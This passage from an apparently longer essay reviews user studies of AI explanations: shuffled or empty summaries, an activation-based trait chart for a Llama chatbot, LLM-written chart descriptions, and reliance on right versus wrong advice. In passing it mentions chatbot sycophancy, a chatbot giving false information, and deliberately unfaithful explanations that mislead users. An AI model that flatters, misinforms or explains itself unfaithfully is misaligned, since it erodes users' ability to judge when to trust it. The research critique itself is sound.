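The first three users can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Among them, more trust still leads to more correct decisions, but only because the model is usually right. If it were right 40% of the time, going from moderate to higher trust would lower the share of correct decisions from 46% to 44%. If a study reports only how often people decide correctly, readers could therefore mistake blind trust for good judgement. The gap between the second and third columns is more informative.

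### Faithful and shuffled summaries

In a hypothetical experiment, three groups use the same image network. The first group sees a faithful summary of each unit. The second sees equally fluent summaries that researchers have shuffled, so each one describes a different unit from the one it is shown with. The third sees no summaries. Trust might be one point out of seven higher in both of the first two groups than in the third.

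If wrong summaries raise users' trust in the network as much as correct ones do, the content of the summaries has made no difference to that trust. The users shown correct summaries may still be right to trust the network.

A larger rise in the first group would be more encouraging, though it could have a trivial cause. Someone who sees a photo of a car next to the summary "windmills and closets" may notice the mismatch without knowing anything about the neuron. A stricter experiment would swap similar summaries, such as "cars" and "trucks".

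The experiment should also measure separately how much users rely on right and wrong answers, because a faithful summary should sometimes lower trust. For example, a summary of Mu and Andreas's "nobody" unit should make users doubt the answer "contradiction" when a sentence contains "nobody". Even an accurate summary of this unit would do harm if it made users trust every answer more.

### Empty and misleading explanations

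No published experiment appears to have shuffled unit summaries in this way, but several have compared real explanations with empty or random ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a study by Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices. Users trusted the system more when it gave a real explanation, and their trust changed just as much when the explanation was empty.

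Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment on when to start claiming US Social Security payments. The 189 participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also read explanations that conveyed the underlying rules, another read explanations that added no new information, and a third read none. All three groups then worked on ten new cases without help.

Participants rated the real and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those who had read the real ones made smaller errors. Those who had read the empty ones did no better than people with no explanation. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, and the explanations taught a task instead of describing a network. Still, the study shows that people can rate two explanations equally even when one helps them perform better.

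People sometimes notice bad explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones for classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any classifier, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. The study also measured trust by how participants changed their own labels after seeing the classifier's. By this measure, participants trusted the 76% classifier most when its explanations were faithful and mistrusted it most when they were random. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted a language model's answers less when its explanations were deliberately unfaithful.

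A random explanation can look like nonsense to someone who knows how they would do the task themselves. A unit summary is harder to judge this way, because the reader can't see the unit's activations and a strange-looking summary can be correct, as "cats; cars" is.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust a model. Those who saw how it really worked generally found it untrustworthy, but some of the explanations led experts to trust it. Their trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Summaries of units could mislead users in the same way even if each one were faithful, because a company could show the units that respond to sensible things and omit the one that responds to "nobody".

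### A display of a chatbot's traits

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested whether people without technical training benefit from seeing information about a model's activations. Eighty online participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 participants saw a circular chart of the traits their instructions were predicted to produce, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could revise their instructions.

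The chart's scores came from Llama 3.2 3B, the small language model that ran the chatbots. The researchers calculated them as follows:

1. For each of eight traits, another language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. Llama responded to every situation under every instruction. A third model rated the responses, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended trait or its opposite.
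3. They averaged Llama's activations over each set of responses. The average for the trait minus the average for its opposite gives a direction, b.
4. For a participant's instructions, they took the activations a at the last token and calculated

score = (a · b) / (length of b),

where a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with average activations of 5 and 6 for empathetic responses and 2 for both neurons for unempathetic ones. Then b is (3, 4), which has length 5. Instructions that produce activations of 2 and 1 get an empathy score of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5, or 2. The program then divided each score by the most extreme score from a set of test instructions, which put the displayed scores between 0 and 1.

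A direction is a unit in the sense used so far, and the trait's name is a one-word description of it. But the researchers chose the word first and then built the direction to match. They did not describe any single neuron or list several meanings for any trait.

### What the scores were checked against

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues had a language model write instructions for each trait at five levels of strength. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It accounted for just over half of the variation for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The researchers picked the layer with the best average result on these same instructions, so the scores might match the requested level less closely on new ones. Shorter instructions got more extreme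 scores than longer ones with the same meaning, which suggests the directions respond to more than the named traits.

This test compares the scores with what the instructions specified. The researchers did not check whether a chatbot with a high sycophancy score flattered people more.

The study's most striking result is that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Before seeing any scores, they predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. They expected it to be more empathetic, honest and funny than its scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. "Misjudged" here means that a prediction differed from the score based on the chatbot's activations. If the score for honesty was wrong, the participant may have been right.

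The figure of 11 also overstates the number of separate mistakes. Participants gave one rating per pair of opposites, such as sycophantic and honest, but the analysis counted each side separately, and the 11 misjudged traits include both sides of three pairs. The scales also differed. Participants rated traits from 0 to 10, while a displayed score of 1 meant as extreme as the most extreme test instructions. Someone who rated a kind chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy did not necessarily mean it was that extreme. Participants' predictions did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more of a trait.

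### More trust without better predictions

After the conversation, participants who had seen the chart reported an average trust of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The group with the chart already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in trust after the conversation was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the groups' questionnaire answers.

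The chart had no detectable effect on what people did. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions with the chart and 1.58 without it, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. The chart also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, but those who saw it rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again.

The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy or too short for the chart to help. One participant found the chart informative. They had asked for honesty, the chart showed that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave them false information. But the study did not ask participants to predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so we don't know whether they learned anything from it. A third group with charts from other people's chatbots would have shown whether the chart's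 content mattered.

### Text that explains a chart

ELIA used a language model to put its charts into words, but every participant saw the text. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared charts with and without such text. Its 128 participants saw explanations of seven models, for tasks such as estimating credit risk and finding faults in circuit boards. Most of the explanations showed which parts of the input affected the model's output. Each participant saw the explanations for all seven models both with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

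| Average rating out of 5 | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The researchers then used a *mediation analysis* to test whether the rise in understanding could account for the rise in trust. The text raised reported understanding by 0.351 points per person, and trust rose by about 0.682 points for each extra point of reported understanding. The product of these two figures is 0.239 points, nearly all of the total 0.255-point rise in trust.

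We would expect this pattern if the text helped people understand the models and they trusted them more as a result. We would also expect it if fluent text only made people feel that they understood, a possibility Truss and colleagues acknowledge. Participants gave both ratings after each chart, so someone who liked the text might have raised both. The researchers did not manipulate understanding separately, so we can't tell from the analysis which rating influenced the other. They also did not test whether participants could predict a model's answers or spot its mistakes.

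The text gave people other reasons to trust the models. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where the original study reported them. For the circuit boards, it wrote that highlighting had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement may be a good reason to trust the system, but it does not explain how the system works. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that was not significant, so many may have skimmed the text.

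Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) found this kind of gap in a study that included a test, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They showed people explanations of a program that estimates cancer risk. Some explanations were charts made with SHAP, a common but complicated way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. Others used a simpler method and appeared as charts or as text, such as "age of 65 increased this risk by 28.743%".

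Among 94 members of the public, the text got higher ratings than the SHAP charts for understanding (6.55 against 5.62 out of 10) and trust (5.41 against 4.82). But when participants had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, they scored about the same as chance with both methods, although the previous page had given the meaning in nearly the same words. The researchers think the question may have been too hard, but it covered the basic meaning of numbers that participants had just said they understood fairly well.

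*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and ordinary language as explanations of a program that searches for good settings. All three raised reported trust, including rules, which are the closest of the three to logical formulas.

### Following right and wrong advice alike

Reliance experiments can show how this extra trust affects decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from law school admission tests. The researchers chose examples on which the model and people were about equally accurate, whereas earlier studies had often used models much more accurate than people, so participants could do well just by agreeing.

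Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with the words supporting the model's answer highlighted. Although this difference is small, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, for both beer reviews and logic questions.

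Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, participants did about 5% better with an explanation than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on the model less.

The researchers tried to improve the explanations by using highlights chosen by a person and by showing the case for a second answer when the model was unsure. For beer reviews, 70% of participants who got both improvements said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But none of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone did.

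Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a newer model. In their experiment, 240 people decided whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the model's separate judgements from the photos alone and from the technical details alone, and some saw written explanations.

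| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Advice and separate judgements | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Advice, separate judgements and explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Participants who saw the most detailed display made the most correct decisions, but they also followed wrong advice most often. Participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 12 percentage points with the simplest display and 13 with the most detailed one. The added detail mostly made people agree with the model more, and all four groups would have done better by agreeing every time.

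Showing the two judgements separately made people follow the advice more when the judgements agreed. This was a mistake, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. This design also meant that participants had nothing to gain from noticing disagreement, so the study can't show whether people would use disagreement when it is informative. Similarly, several unit summaries that all point to "vehicle" might look like independent evidence even if the units get their information from the same earlier neurons.

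*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a list of five phrases for a unit could seem more thorough than a single phrase.

Some kinds of information help people judge when to trust a suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. It also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking an answer easier than trusting it. A unit summary usually doesn't let the user check the answer directly, as a source does.

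### Trust in different parts of a system

An explanation can be useful when it tells people how to control a system. In *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024), 20 people played a game in which they crossed a grid while avoiding enemies. A program monitored their faces through a camera and offered a hint when it detected surprise or a negative emotion. Players who accepted the hint saw the enemies' next moves and a recommended move, which they could follow or ignore.

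Half the players received explanations. They watched a five-minute video about which emotions trigger hints and which facial movements indicate each emotion. During the game, they could also open a window that showed the movements behind the latest prediction, such as "nose wrinkled". The game's program used these movements to identify the emotion, so the explanations described steps it really took, whereas in the same first author's later study of facial expressions, a second network produced such phrases.

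Players with explanations triggered more hints per game than players without them (2.76 compared with 0.66) and had fewer collisions (0.32 compared with 0.99). In a final test, where players had to move a piece using only their facial expressions, those with explanations scored about twice as high, so they had learned how to work the program. They also reported more trust, accepted a larger share of the hints and followed the recommended moves more often.

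The pattern changed in cases where players had opened the window. They accepted more hints than the group without explanations, but did not follow the recommended moves significantly more often. Nahulanthran and colleagues conclude that the window increased trust in the timing of the hints but not in the quality of the moves. That would make sense, since the window explained only how the program read faces. But with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference in how often the groups followed the moves.

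The study also did not include deliberately bad recommendations, so it didn't test whether players would reject them. Much of the benefit may have come from the video's instructions on which expressions to make. A summary of one unit in a large network rarely gives users such practical guidance.
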